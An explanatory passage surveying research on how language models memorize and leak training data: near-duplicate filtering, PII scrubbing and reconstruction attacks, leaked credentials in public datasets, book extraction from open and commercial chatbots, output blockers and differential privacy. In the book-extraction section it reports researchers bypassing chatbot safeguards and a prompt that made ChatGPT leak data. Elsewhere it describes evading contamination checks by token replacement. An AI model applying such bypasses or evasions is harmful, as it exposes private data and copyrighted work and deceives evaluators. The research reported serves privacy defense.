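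Near copies also weaken Goldfish loss, a defense that developers can apply during training. It leaves some tokens of each passage out of what the model learns to predict, choosing the same tokens in every exact copy. A small change in wording can alter which tokens are left out, so the model can learn from one version what was left out of another. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, calls this a key limitation of the method.

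### What "not in the training data" means

Developers and researchers often decide whether a model saw a text by checking for overlap with its training data. According to Liu and colleagues, OpenAI looked for shared strings of 50 characters when it checked GPT-4's training data for test questions, and Meta looked for shared runs of eight tokens for Llama 3. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a study of what models reveal about their training data, searched 8.3 tebibytes of text for overlaps of at least 40 words with documents that were supposed to be new to the model. The researchers removed 156 documents as a result, but according to the paper, shorter or heavily paraphrased overlaps may remain.

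Even if such a search shows that a corpus lacks a given run of words, a model trained on the corpus may still be able to produce them. This matters in copyright cases, where a court may order a developer to open its training data to a writer. In a conference talk on the deletion experiment, *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?*, Liu (2025) asks how the writer would then check ten trillion tokens for an article that might be there in altered form. It also matters for unlearning, because researchers usually treat a model retrained without the unwanted data as the ideal result, and in the deletion experiment such models still produced some of that data.

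Someone who knows the matching rule can exploit the gap deliberately. Liu and colleagues took three recent texts of about 250 tokens each, including a news excerpt about the sprinter Noah Lyles, and made 2,000 altered versions of each. They fine-tuned models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters on these versions. When about half the tokens in each version were replaced at random, even the smallest model learned to complete the target text word for word. Cutting the text into 25-token pieces padded with random tokens mostly failed. A dishonest developer could use random replacement to train on test questions without an overlap check detecting it. But the method requires already having the text, and the team did not manage to produce the same effect with natural data.

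Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, object to the claim that the models in the deletion experiment completed text they had not trained on. In their view, a model that has seen a near copy has seen the text. They propose a definition that allows for small differences:

s is in the training data if the data contain some sequence y, as long as s, with d(y, s) ≤ ε

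Here d measures how different two sequences are, for example by the number of edits between them, and ε is the largest difference that still counts as a copy. With ε = 0, only exact copies count. With a tolerance of a few tokens, the Sixth Amendment still counts as part of the training data after the deletion. Liu and colleagues trace the deleted texts that their models still complete to near copies, so the two teams disagree mainly about what to call those copies. The wider definition better describes what a model can learn from, but a developer still has to choose ε and then find every y within it.

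Cooper and colleagues also separate leaks from lucky guesses by running the same test on comparable text that the model cannot have seen. They gave a 32-billion-parameter model passages from Wikipedia entries dated before and after the end of its training data. For 10-token continuations, it completed 7.54% of the older passages, compared with a chance rate of 1.84%, so about a quarter of the apparent memorization could be predictable text that the model guessed. For 50-token continuations, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%. The deletion experiment used continuations of 25 tokens, between these two lengths, so the model may have guessed some of the deleted text it still completed.

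### Stricter matching and what it deletes

A developer can prevent much of this by filtering more strictly. In the deletion experiment, deleting 20-token matches instead of only exact copies cut the share of deleted texts that the 1.6-billion-parameter model still completed from 40% to 8%, and removed 0.6% of the corpus. Deleting ten-token matches cut the share to 2.6% and removed 1.6% of the corpus. For most purposes, the reduction would justify the lost data.

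Beyond that point, the amount of deleted text rises sharply. The passages on that model's list came to 7.6 million tokens. To suppress them, the ten-token filter deleted about 540 million tokens and the five-token filter about 10.4 billion. Deleting the additional ten billion tokens prevented only about 2,300 more completions. Almost all of that text must have been harmless, since a phrase as ordinary as "at the end of the" is enough for the filter to match two unrelated pages.

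A filter that counts the edits between two texts is more precise than one that looks for short runs of shared words. It would match the two sentences about Marta Lind, which differ by one word, without also deleting every page that shares a stock phrase with them. But counting edits is so slow that Shilov and colleagues scanned only 5% of SlimPajama for their 100 sequences and extrapolated. Liu says comparing texts by meaning also takes too much computation for trillions of tokens.

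Filtering by edit count can also delete useful text. For example, SlimPajama contains Wikipedia articles on French communes that are almost identical except for the name and a few facts. A filter that allows enough edits to treat these articles as duplicates could remove all but one, along with the facts about the other communes.

The search takes far fewer resources when a developer has a short list of texts to remove, such as pages named in takedown requests, because it only has to compare the corpus with the list. No such list exists for most of the personal details in a web crawl.

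## Scrubbing personal details

Scrubbing personally identifiable information (PII) targets types of detail, regardless of whose they are, because developers cannot list every private phone number in a web crawl but can search for strings that look like phone numbers.

### Patterns, taggers and placeholders

Some personal details have a fixed format. An email address has an @ sign followed by a domain name, and a North American phone number has ten digits in one of a few common groupings. Scrubbers find these details with regular expressions, which are short formulas that describe patterns of characters. Regular expressions are fast and catch nearly every email address in the standard form, but they miss addresses that people spell out in words to avoid spam.

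Names have no fixed format, and many are also ordinary words. "Hope" at the start of a sentence could be a person, a town or a verb. Scrubbers find names with a tagger, a model trained on hand-labelled text to mark which words refer to people, places or organizations.

Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, describe the usual procedure. The scrubber goes through the data sentence by sentence, has the tagger list the personal details in each one, and replaces every detail with the same neutral mask. Some scrubbers instead use placeholders that show what kind of detail was there. The invented newspaper sentence about Marta Lind would then begin like this:

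> NAME, 62, of ADDRESS in PLACE, told the council Monday that engineers had found a cracked main under the road, promised to mend it by spring and then left the trench open all summer.

Deleting the details would leave "62, of in, told the council", and a model trained on enough text like that might learn to write that way. A scrubber can also give each person a code and use it wherever that person appears. The model can then learn that the woman at the council meeting is the one who wrote to the water company. But an attacker can also gather everything the model produces about one code and work out who it stands for. Lukas and colleagues chose the neutral mask, which protects privacy best but reduces usefulness the most.

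Taggers do best on the names and formats that were common in their labelled text. Lukas and colleagues cite a test on clinical notes in which taggers found 97% of names but only 80% of care-unit numbers. Taggers also tend to do worse on rare surnames and on addresses written in another country's order. A tagger that misses a surname in one document will probably miss it in the next, so the same people stay exposed throughout the corpus.

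Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) write in *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* that each language also needs its own labelled text, and that researchers mostly test privacy defenses in only one language. They took English web passages that led up to an email address, phone number or Twitter handle and translated them into Italian, Spanish, French and German. Models still supplied some of the details when prompted with the translations, but far fewer when prompted with paraphrases of the original. If this also works in the other direction, a model could reveal a phone number that a scrubber missed on an Italian page to someone who asks in English.

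### Three ways to test for leaked details

Lukas and colleagues defined three tests for leaked personal details. They fine-tuned four versions of GPT-2 on court cases, company emails and reviews of healthcare facilities. The tests assume an attacker who can query the model and see the probability of each possible next token, but not the model's weights.

In the extraction test, the attacker knows nothing about the training data and collects whatever personal details the model produces. Even a name can do harm. If a hospital trained the model on notes about cancer patients, a leaked name reveals that person's diagnosis.

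In the reconstruction test, the attacker has a sentence from the training data with one detail masked and tries to recover it. The inference test adds a list of candidates, such as ten towns, one of which is correct. In both cases the attacker can put each candidate C between the text before the gap, S₀, and the text after it, S₁, and calculate the model's perplexity on the full sentence of n tokens:

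PPL(S₀ C S₁) = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁))

The candidate with the lowest perplexity is the best guess. Earlier attacks used only the text before the gap. Lukas and colleagues also used the text after it, and correctly reconstructed up to ten times as many details.

These tests can miss leakage from models trained on scrubbed text. The team had no hand-checked list of the personal details in their data, so they counted only what a tagger marked. A scrubber that relies on the same tagger masks exactly those details, so a model trained on the scrubbed text could pass all three tests and still have learned every name the tagger missed. Lukas and colleagues conclude that scrubbing reduces leakage but does not prevent it. The best evidence that it does not prevent leakage is the taggers' known miss rates. They also found that scrubbing made the models noticeably worse at predicting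 text, raising perplexity about as much as differential privacy did.

### Scrubbing medical and legal conversations

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Supervised Finetuned Models*, took medical and legal questions from Reddit and assigned them to invented users with names, birth dates and contact details. A language model then extended each exchange with requests that call for those details, such as drafting an email to a doctor. The researchers therefore knew where every planted detail was, and the models they fine-tuned could not have learned about the fictional users in pretraining.

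In the main attack, someone who knows a user's name tries to get another detail from the fine-tuned model. A likely answer isn't always a leaked one, since models favor some birth dates, such as January 1, for everyone. For cities and birth dates, the attack therefore scores each candidate by how much the name raises its probability:

score = log P(candidate | prompt with the name) − log P(candidate | prompt without it)

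The researchers first attacked a 7-billion-parameter model trained on unscrubbed conversations. Given only a person's name and 50 guesses, the attack found 15.7% of cities in the medical data and 36.0% in the legal data. It found about 15% of email addresses in each dataset, but less than 0.5% of birth dates. The model guessed some of the correct email addresses rather than memorizing them, because addresses often contain the owner's name. In a variant with 100 guesses, it produced 14.7% of the medical addresses after fine-tuning and 5.3% before it had seen any of them.

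Furukawa and Oprea then ran Presidio, a Microsoft scrubbing tool, over the conversations. The table shows its results on the medical data, which were almost identical to those on the legal data. A detail counts as caught if Presidio masked it, even under the wrong label.

| Kind of detail | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 100% | 100% |
| Phone numbers | 99% | 99% |
| Names of people | 100% | 69% |
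| Web addresses | 100% | 63% |
| Places | 62% | 56% |
| Dates and times | 100% | 13% |

The tool missed more than a third of places, which appear as cities, street names and full addresses. It caught every date, but 87% of what it masked as a date was not personal information, and was often another number such as a ZIP code or a quantity of medication, which a medical model needs to learn about. The tool was less reliable at labelling details than at masking them. For example, it masked 99% of phone numbers but labelled only 78% of them as phone numbers.

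The perfect recall on names may not carry over to real text, because the researchers generated the names and a language model wrote much of the text around them.

Furukawa and Oprea do not report how often their attack succeeds against a model trained on the scrubbed conversations, so the benefit of scrubbing must be judged from the error rates. Scrubbing should protect email addresses almost completely, since none were left for the model to learn. Many cities remained, but nearly all of the people's names were removed, and a city without a name beside it is of little use to an attacker who starts from the name.

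Scrubbing can also make a model's answers less usable. After scrubbing, only 64.3% of answers in the medical setting and 84.8% in the legal setting were free of placeholders. A patient who gives a date of birth and asks for an email to a doctor may therefore get a draft with a placeholder instead of the date. This happens because scrubbing removes the personal details from the examples the model needs to learn to copy a user's details into a document.

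### Real addresses and plausible ones

Models can also produce personal details that belong to nobody. Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, separated real details from invented ones by checking them against the training data. They studied models trained on the Pile, which contains a large public collection of emails from the energy company Enron, and listed 86,689 email addresses that appear in both the original collection and the Pile's version.

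The team prompted one of the models, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, 5,000 times with a blank email header that contained no text from any real message. On average over three runs, it produced 4,963 different strings in the form of an email address, and 374 of them, or 7.5%, were on the list. With a different set of prompts, a GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion parameters produced 1,632 plausible addresses, of which only 27, or 1.7%, were on the list. Counting every plausible address would have overstated that model's verified leakage by a factor of about 60.

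The verified counts can be too low or too high. The team checked only Enron addresses, so a real address from elsewhere in the Pile counts as invented. A model can also guess a real address it hasn't memorized by combining a common name with the company's usual format. A correct guess still exposes the address's owner, but masking that address in the training data would not prevent the guess as long as the model could learn the format from other addresses.

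Larger models leaked more. Among the Pythia models, which share the same data and design, the number of verified email addresses per run rose from 6 at 160 million parameters to 263 at 1.4 billion. Knowing real training text hardly helped an attacker extract email addresses. Prompts taken from actual Enron emails extracted 413 addresses from GPT-J, compared with 374 with the blank headers. It helped more with phone numbers, raising the count from 76 to 180.

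Repetition had the largest effect. Across all the models and prompts, the team recovered 3 of the 1,806 addresses that appear once in the data (about 0.2%) and 1,191 of the 4,422 that appear at least 50 times (about 27%). This suggests that even an imperfect scrubber can help a great deal if its misses are random. A scrubber that misses 3% of mentions would leave one or two copies of a detail that appears 50 times, and addresses with so few copies rarely leaked. But if the scrubber misses a detail because of its format, all 50 copies may survive.

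Scrubbers handle email addresses best, and a simple pattern search over the Pile would probably have masked nearly all of the addresses that GPT-J leaked. Once an unscrubbed model's weights are public, an attacker can change its internal activations as well as write prompts. Marchyok, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Universal Activation Directions for PII Leakage in Language Models*, found that a fixed change to a model's activations makes it output more personal details, and that reversing the change can suppress them.

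### What remains in public datasets

Public datasets still contain large amounts of sensitive text that automatic tools can find. In June 2026, the security company Truffle Security published the results of scanning every public dataset on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models and training data. The company searched 7.6 petabytes of files and found 221,303 different passwords, keys and other credentials that still worked, spread across 6,003 datasets (Ayrey, 2026, *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets*).

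The credentials found included 8,594 database logins, 8,557 keys to Google cloud services and 223 tokens that let the holder change code on GitHub. Many gave access to little of value. The database names suggested tutorials and hobby projects, and half of the most common type of database held less than 2.8 megabytes. But one credential gave access to 393 gigabytes of personal information, which Ayrey estimates covers about 3.7% of the world's population.

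Truffle Security makes software for finding such secrets, so it benefits from reporting a large number. The scan suggests that many people who publish datasets never scan them, but it does not show that any model memorized a credential or that developers trained on all of these datasets. Credentials are among the easier secrets to scrub, because many have a recognizable format and a scanner can test whether they work. They are also easier to make safe after a leak, because the owner can cancel a key but cannot change a personal detail such as a date of birth.

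One of the keys spread after someone at a Brazilian lending company pasted code containing it into a chatbot. The conversation ended up in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public dataset of chatbot conversations, and about 18 copies of the dataset now exist. A developer who combined several of them without removing duplicates would train on the key repeatedly.

Image collections have the same problem. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) reports an audit that found personal information in DataComp CommonPool, a public dataset of 12.8 billion images with accompanying text from the web. The auditors argue that fixing a widely used dataset may be more effective than dealing with each model separately, because every model trained on it inherits the risk. They also question how privacy laws treat "publicly available" data. A scrubber that reads only text would miss details inside a picture, such as a photographed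 letter.

### Removing one person's details can expose another's

Removing some personal details can make a model more likely to leak others. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) found in *The Privacy Onion Effect* that removing the training records most vulnerable to a privacy attack made other, previously safe records vulnerable to the same attack.

*SoK* (2023), a survey of research on memorization, explains this as a kind of substitution. Removing an unusual record takes away the information it carried, so the model relies more on the records that remain. How strongly a model memorizes a record therefore depends partly on the other records in the data.

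In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) inserted Enron email addresses into Wikipedia text, each once, and fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 on the result. At regular intervals during training, they prompted the model with 25,000 short snippets of web text and recorded which of the addresses it produced.

Many addresses did not appear in the model's output soon after it trained on them, but did appear after it trained on other people's addresses. Up to a third of the memorization was of this kind. The trigger was usually a similar name, so training on one John's address could lead the model to produce the address of another John from earlier in the data. To confirm this, the researchers took 177 addresses that had emerged late, removed later text containing the same names, and repeated that part of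 the training. The model then produced only 10 of the 177 addresses.

Borkar and colleagues found that adding new addresses to the training data made the model leak up to 7.5 times as many of the other addresses. Removing addresses and retraining could also cause the model to memorize ones it had not memorized before. A company that honors one person's deletion request might therefore expose somebody else. Predicting who would be exposed is hard because chance also affects which addresses a model memorizes, which is partly why the researchers ran their experiments five times with different random starting conditions.

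Neither of these studies tested a scrubber, which masks many people's details at once. Judging by the 177 addresses, scrubbing should be safer than removing people one by one, because it also removes the similar names that lead a model to reveal an address. But the details a scrubber misses could become easier to extract once the others are gone. Taggers are most likely to miss people with unusual names, and those people's records may also be the ones a model is most likely to memorize.

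### Identifying people from redacted text

Scrubbing a text does not make the person in it anonymous. The scrubbed version of Marta Lind's story still has her age, the day of the council meeting and the cracked water main. Anyone with the council's minutes could probably find her name. Lukas and colleagues call details like these quasi-identifiers because they identify someone only in combination. They cite an estimate that sex, date of birth and postal code together single out 63% to 87% of people in the United States. A scrubber can mask dates and postal codes, but no publicly available tagger marks descriptions of someone's appearance.

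Language models make it easier to use such clues. Makhlouf and colleagues describe a social media post that mentions traffic near the Industrial Area roundabout, the price of karak (a spiced tea), and watching the opening of the 2010 Asian Games after school. The post names no one, but it suggests that the writer lives in Qatar and is about 28 to 33 years old. The team tested ten models on inferences like this, using 525 synthetic conversations. Models with more pretraining data generally did better, though the models also differed in other ways.

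A model can infer personal details about a writer from text that an attacker supplies, using only general knowledge about places, prices and events. Scrubbing the writer's details from the training data would not prevent this, because the model does not need to have memorized them.

Getting a model to name a person from its own training data is much harder. Furukawa and Oprea described users' backgrounds to a model fine-tuned on their unscrubbed medical conversations and allowed 100 guesses at each name. The model was right 2.4% of the time, compared with 1.6% before fine-tuning. When given a few key words describing the users' symptoms, it was right 1.5% of the time, compared with 0.4% before fine-tuning.

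Redacted text is more dangerous when the model was trained on the original. An attacker might get a redacted copy of the training data through a leak or a court order, then use the model to guess the missing details. In another of Furukawa and Oprea's tests, 50 guesses recovered 3.0% of birth dates when the attacker had the redacted conversations, but only 0.1% when the attacker had just the names.

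The risk is greater for diffusion language models, which fill in masked words anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right. Wang and Asokan (2026), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, fine-tuned two of them on 10,000 Enron emails. An attacker with a redacted copy of the emails could recover 2.5 to 4.5 times as many personal details as one who prompted with only the text before each detail. From one of the models, the attacker recovered 40.5% of the email addresses. Conventional models are also at risk, since Lukas and colleagues' reconstruction attack uses the text on both sides of a gap too. If a developer redacts a dataset only for publication and trains on the original, the published copy can help outsiders recover the redacted details.

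## Books recovered from trained models

Much of the evidence so far comes from models that researchers trained or fine-tuned themselves. Researchers can use books to test the larger models that companies build, because anyone with a copy of a book can compare it word for word with a model's output. Ordinary data cleaning also does little to keep books out of training data. Rules and classifiers that remove low-quality pages would generally keep a novel because it is long and well edited, and deduplication removes only extra copies.

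### An early leak from ChatGPT

In 2023, Nasr and colleagues recovered training data from gpt-3.5-turbo, a model behind ChatGPT. Under ordinary prompting, the model had seemed about 50 times more private than any earlier model. The team then found a prompt that made it stop answering like an assistant and leak training data 150 times as often. For about $200, they recovered more than ten thousand passages, and they estimated that further queries could yield over ten times as many.

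OpenAI keeps its training data secret, so the team compared the output with nine terabytes of public web text. As in their tests on the Pythia models, they counted only matches of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words. The attack failed on every other commercial model they tried, but it showed that training a model to behave as an assistant can suppress memorized text without removing it.

### Measuring a book passage by passage

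In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. They drew half of the books at random and chose the rest, which included bestsellers, obscure titles and works by authors suing Meta.

The researchers' test gives the model 50 tokens of a book and calculates the probability that it continues with exactly the next 50. It repeats this every ten characters until the end of the book. *The Great Gatsby* yields about 27,000 overlapping passages. A single run of the model over a passage gives the probability of every correct token, so the test does not require generating any text.

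Suppose a model gives each correct token in a 50-token continuation a probability of 91.2%. The probability of producing the full continuation is then 0.912⁵⁰, or about 1%, and a 95% chance of seeing it at least once would require about 300 attempts. If the model gave each token only 50%, the continuation would appear about once in a quadrillion attempts.

Cooper and colleagues counted a continuation as extracted if the model had at least a 0.1% chance of generating it, or one in 1,000. Coverage is the share of a book's characters in at least one extracted continuation. To check that the threshold was high enough, they ran the same test on books published in 2025, after Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models. Apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, the most probable continuation in one of these books, the novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*, had a chance of about one in 10 quadrillion.

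### One Harry Potter book and 199 others

The table shows, for three of the models, how much of two novels each had memorized. Each column counts only passages that the model reproduces with at least the stated probability per attempt.

| Model | Book | 1% or more | 10% or more | 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
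| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

The test supplies 50 tokens of the real text every time, so high coverage does not by itself mean that anyone could extract the whole book at once. Llama 3.1 70B, however, generated nearly the whole Harry Potter book from the first few words of its first chapter. The result scored 0.992 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical.

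Most of the 200 books were more like *Sandman Slim*, with coverage below 2% even in Llama 3.1 70B. That model's extraction rate on random passages from Books3 averaged about 0.6%, although it had memorized a few books almost completely. The low figures also depend on prompt length. Coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prompts to nearly 80% with 800-token prompts.

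Popular books tended to leak most, as expected, since repetition increases memorization. But models of similar size differed greatly on the same book. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 49.1% of *The Alchemist*, compared with 5.8% for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B and 3.9% for DeepSeek V1 67B. Newer Llama models also typically memorized more than older ones of similar size, although Meta trained all of them on Books3. The presence of a book in the training data therefore only partly determines how much of it a model memorizes, and the study can't show which of Meta's other choices made the difference.

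### Memorized text that nobody could extract

A threshold of one in 1,000 misses text that a model has memorized weakly. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues set a lower threshold by pairing each book with a recent book by the same author that Llama 3.1 70B could not have seen. They removed quotations of older works from the recent book, such as lines from Poe's "The Raven" in a *Hunger Games* prequel, and took the probability of the most probable remaining passage as the highest the model could reach by guessing. Across four pairs, that limit was between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹.

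By this standard the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* and 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*, but practically nothing of *Killer Instinct*. Much of the memorized text would take too many attempts to extract in practice. An attacker making 1,000 attempts a second would need nearly seven times the age of the universe to have a 95% chance of producing a passage with probability 10⁻²¹. With up to 100,000 attempts per passage, the attacker could expect to extract 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word, or 18.7% if each passage can differ by up to five tokens.

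The difference between what a model has memorized and what people can extract from it matters in copyright cases. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, count more than 100 pending lawsuits over generative AI and copyright. In November 2025, a German court held that ChatGPT contained a copy of song lyrics that it could output, while a British court held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of its training images. Lemley has represented AI companies in such cases. He and Cooper expect US courts to find a copy inside a model only if extracting the work is straightforward. Under that test, the number of attempts needed to extract the work and their cost would help decide the case.

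### Four commercial systems

The open-weight models in the 200-book study simply continue a text. Commercial chatbots have safety training and often output filters, both meant partly to prevent copying. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four such chatbots in August and September 2025, mostly with books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized heavily. The researchers supplied only a short opening passage from each book.

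Long outputs drift from the original in small ways, so the team used a near-verbatim measure. It finds runs of words that match the book in the same order, joins runs separated by only a few words, and discards any joined block with fewer than 100 matching words. The score is the share of the book's words in the blocks that remain. These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

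| System | Share of book recovered | Longest block (words) | Cost of generating the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

The researchers had to bypass the safeguards of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 before either model began reproducing a book, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 did so when simply asked. Claude also produced at least 94% of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. Most other runs recovered 10% of the book or less, and none of the models began reproducing a novel published after their training.

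Ahmed and colleagues warn against ranking the four systems by these numbers, because they used different settings for each and usually report only the best run. GPT-4.1 scored low partly because it refused to continue after the first chapter. The team recovered more text when it started again from later chapters. Even 4% of the Harry Potter book is about 3,200 words. The companies have since released newer models, which the study does not cover.

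### What the leaks show about filtering

None of these studies compares models trained with and without filtering, and the developers do not publish their filters. Meta included Books3 in Llama's training data, so the Harry Potter result shows what can happen when a developer leaves a book in, but it is not evidence that a book filter failed.

Microsoft's Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books, is the closest to a filtered model in the 200-book study. Cooper and colleagues tested it on *We Were Eight Years in Power*, an essay collection by Ta-Nehisi Coates. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized most of the book. Phi 4 completed text in only four small areas, all famous quotations, including verses from the King James Bible and part of a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. This suggests that leaving out whole books prevents most copying from them, although Phi 4 and Llama differ in many other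 ways.

Deleting a famous book's file from the training data leaves in place the web pages that quote the book. The seven largest models in the study had all memorized the same two parts of *Beloved*, which contain lines that many websites repeat. A model trained without the Books3 copy of the novel would probably still be able to complete those lines.

Longer passages seem to come from complete copies of books. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) extracted text from three large models and searched for it in two web collections totaling more than eight trillion tokens. About 90% of the extracted passages longer than 150 words were in neither collection, while 80 of the 81 books tested were in Books3 or LibGen, another pirate library. The search looked only for exact matches, so it would have missed copies that differed by a word or two. Still, if complete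 copies are the main source, a developer can prevent much of the worst copying by removing a limited number of files, which is far easier than finding every quotation.

### The dispute over short matches

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu and colleagues report that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 reproduced up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books after fine-tuning on other text. Cooper (2026) rejects that figure in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, in a dispute over how to count leaks. Cooper, who worked on both of the book studies above, published the critique after current and would-be plaintiffs asked about citing the result in court.

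The figure counts any matching run of five words or more, whereas researchers usually require about 37. A five-word phrase such as "two cups on the table" could appear in any novel. The prompts also summarized the passage to be reproduced, so a capable model could rebuild short phrases from the names and events in the summary. Liu and colleagues excluded five-word runs that also appeared in the prompt, but this misses phrases that the model made by rearranging the prompt's words. They also generated 100 outputs for every excerpt and pooled the matches, which are scattered fragments that a reader could put in order only with the book in hand. Cooper estimates that generating the GPT-4o outputs alone cost about $11,500.

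Liu and colleagues' own breakdown supports the objection about length. When the fine-tuning text and the test book had different authors, 76.6% of the words counted as recovered were in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more. They compared their results with matches between unrelated books, which were much rarer, but that comparison measures chance overlap. It does not show how much a summary helps a model reconstruct a passage it has never seen. Cooper argues that they should have run the whole procedure on books published after the models were trained.

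The long runs are much stronger evidence of extraction. Cooper accepts that the unbroken runs of hundreds of words, the longest of which exceeds 460, are genuine extraction. For GPT-4o, runs of more than 50 words covered 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*. The evidence therefore supports extensive recovery of a few books, but the 85–90% figure is not a reliable measure of how much the models had memorized.

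Some researchers argue instead that extraction is weak evidence of memorization, because models can complete text absent from their training data. Cooper and colleagues reply that extraction tests need a comparison with text the model has not seen. They found that a published method, which had made a model output a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, worked equally well on a remark the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model's training. Success with that method therefore does not show memorization. The methods in the book studies pass this check because they recovered almost nothing from new books except boilerplate and older quotations.

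### Blocking copied output

A developer can also leave the text in the training data and block the model from repeating it. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built such a blocker for GPT-Neo in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*. Each time the model proposes a token, the blocker checks whether that token would complete a ten-token sequence from a list taken from the training data. If it would, the model has to choose a different token.

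The blocker made the output less similar to the training text, but many near copies got through. Changing one token in every ten is enough to avoid a match, which a reader may hardly notice. The models misspelled a word, altered the spacing or wrote "&" for "and", then continued the memorized passage. The blocker's list also contained only token sequences that occurred at least ten times in the Pile, which kept it small but would leave a rare private passage unprotected.

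Commercial filters have also let memorized text through. GitHub's coding assistant Copilot had an option to block suggestions that shared roughly 150 characters with public code, but it still produced a well-known function from the video game Quake with the variable names in French. Google's filter against reciting copyrighted text interrupted some of Ahmed and colleagues' early runs on Gemini 2.5 Pro but did not stop them from recovering three-quarters of the Harry Potter book.

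Blocking is still useful, because a developer can add a text to the blocklist after a complaint without retraining the model. But the memorized text stays in the weights, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the blocker. Safety training also leaves the text in the weights. Liu and colleagues found that the original Llama 3.1 405B readily reproduced books, while the version Meta had trained to follow instructions hardly did. After they fine-tuned that version on novels by Haruki Murakami, it reproduced most of what the original could, including text by other authors.

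## Training with differential privacy

Filtering doesn't protect sensitive data that the filter misses. Differential privacy avoids this problem by limiting how much any single training record can change the finished model, whatever the record contains.

The largest language model pretrained with differential privacy is VaultGemma, an open-weight model with 1 billion parameters that Google released in September 2025. Google trained it on the same 13 trillion tokens of web pages, code and scientific articles as an earlier model, Gemma 2 27B, according to the technical report *VaultGemma* (2025). Many developers apply differential privacy only when they fine-tune a model on sensitive data. That protects the fine-tuning data, but the model may already have memorized personal details during pretraining.

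### What the guarantee covers

Suppose a developer trains a model on a dataset D, and then trains another on D′, which is the same except that it lacks one record. Training involves chance, so each dataset can lead to many different models, some more probable than others. A training procedure A is differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set O of possible outcomes,

P(A(D) ∈ O) ≤ e^ε × P(A(D′) ∈ O) + δ

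The same must hold with D and D′ swapped. An outcome can be anything someone might observe about the model, such as it completing a certain sentence with Marta Lind's address.

Epsilon (ε), also called the privacy budget, limits how much more likely one record can make any outcome. If ε were 0, the record would have no effect. VaultGemma's ε is at most 2, so one record can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most e², or about 7.4. The probability can exceed that limit by up to delta (δ), which for VaultGemma is at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about one in nine billion.

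The practical value of this limit depends on how easily an attacker could guess the secret anyway. Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, prove that

P(extraction) ≤ δ + e^ε × P(guess)

Here P(guess) is the chance that the attacker's best list of guesses would include the secret if the model had never seen the record. For a random ten-digit number and a single guess, P(guess) is one in ten billion, and VaultGemma's guarantee keeps the chance of extraction below one in a billion. For a birth date that could be any of 25,000 days, the limit is about one in 3,400. But if the attacker knows that someone lives in one of ten equally likely towns, the chance of naming the right one could rise from 10% to 74% without breaking the guarantee.

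The limit applies to anything anyone later does with the weights, as long as they don't bring in the protected record from another source. So no prompt or further training can undo differential privacy, whereas an attacker can remove an output filter or fine-tune away a model's refusals.

The developer chooses what counts as a "record", such as a sentence, a document or everything one person has written. For VaultGemma, it is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google split long documents into sequences and packed short documents together, so a sequence might hold part of a novel or several unrelated web pages.

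### Private training step by step

A developer trains a language model in many small steps. Each step uses a batch of examples to calculate a gradient, a list with one number per weight that shows how to adjust the weights to predict those examples better. Ordinary training needs only the average gradient for the batch. The standard private method, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), works as follows:

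1. Calculate a separate gradient for each example.
2. Clip each gradient, which means shrinking it if its length exceeds a fixed limit. With a limit of 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). An example with very unusual text then has no more pull on the weights than the limit allows.
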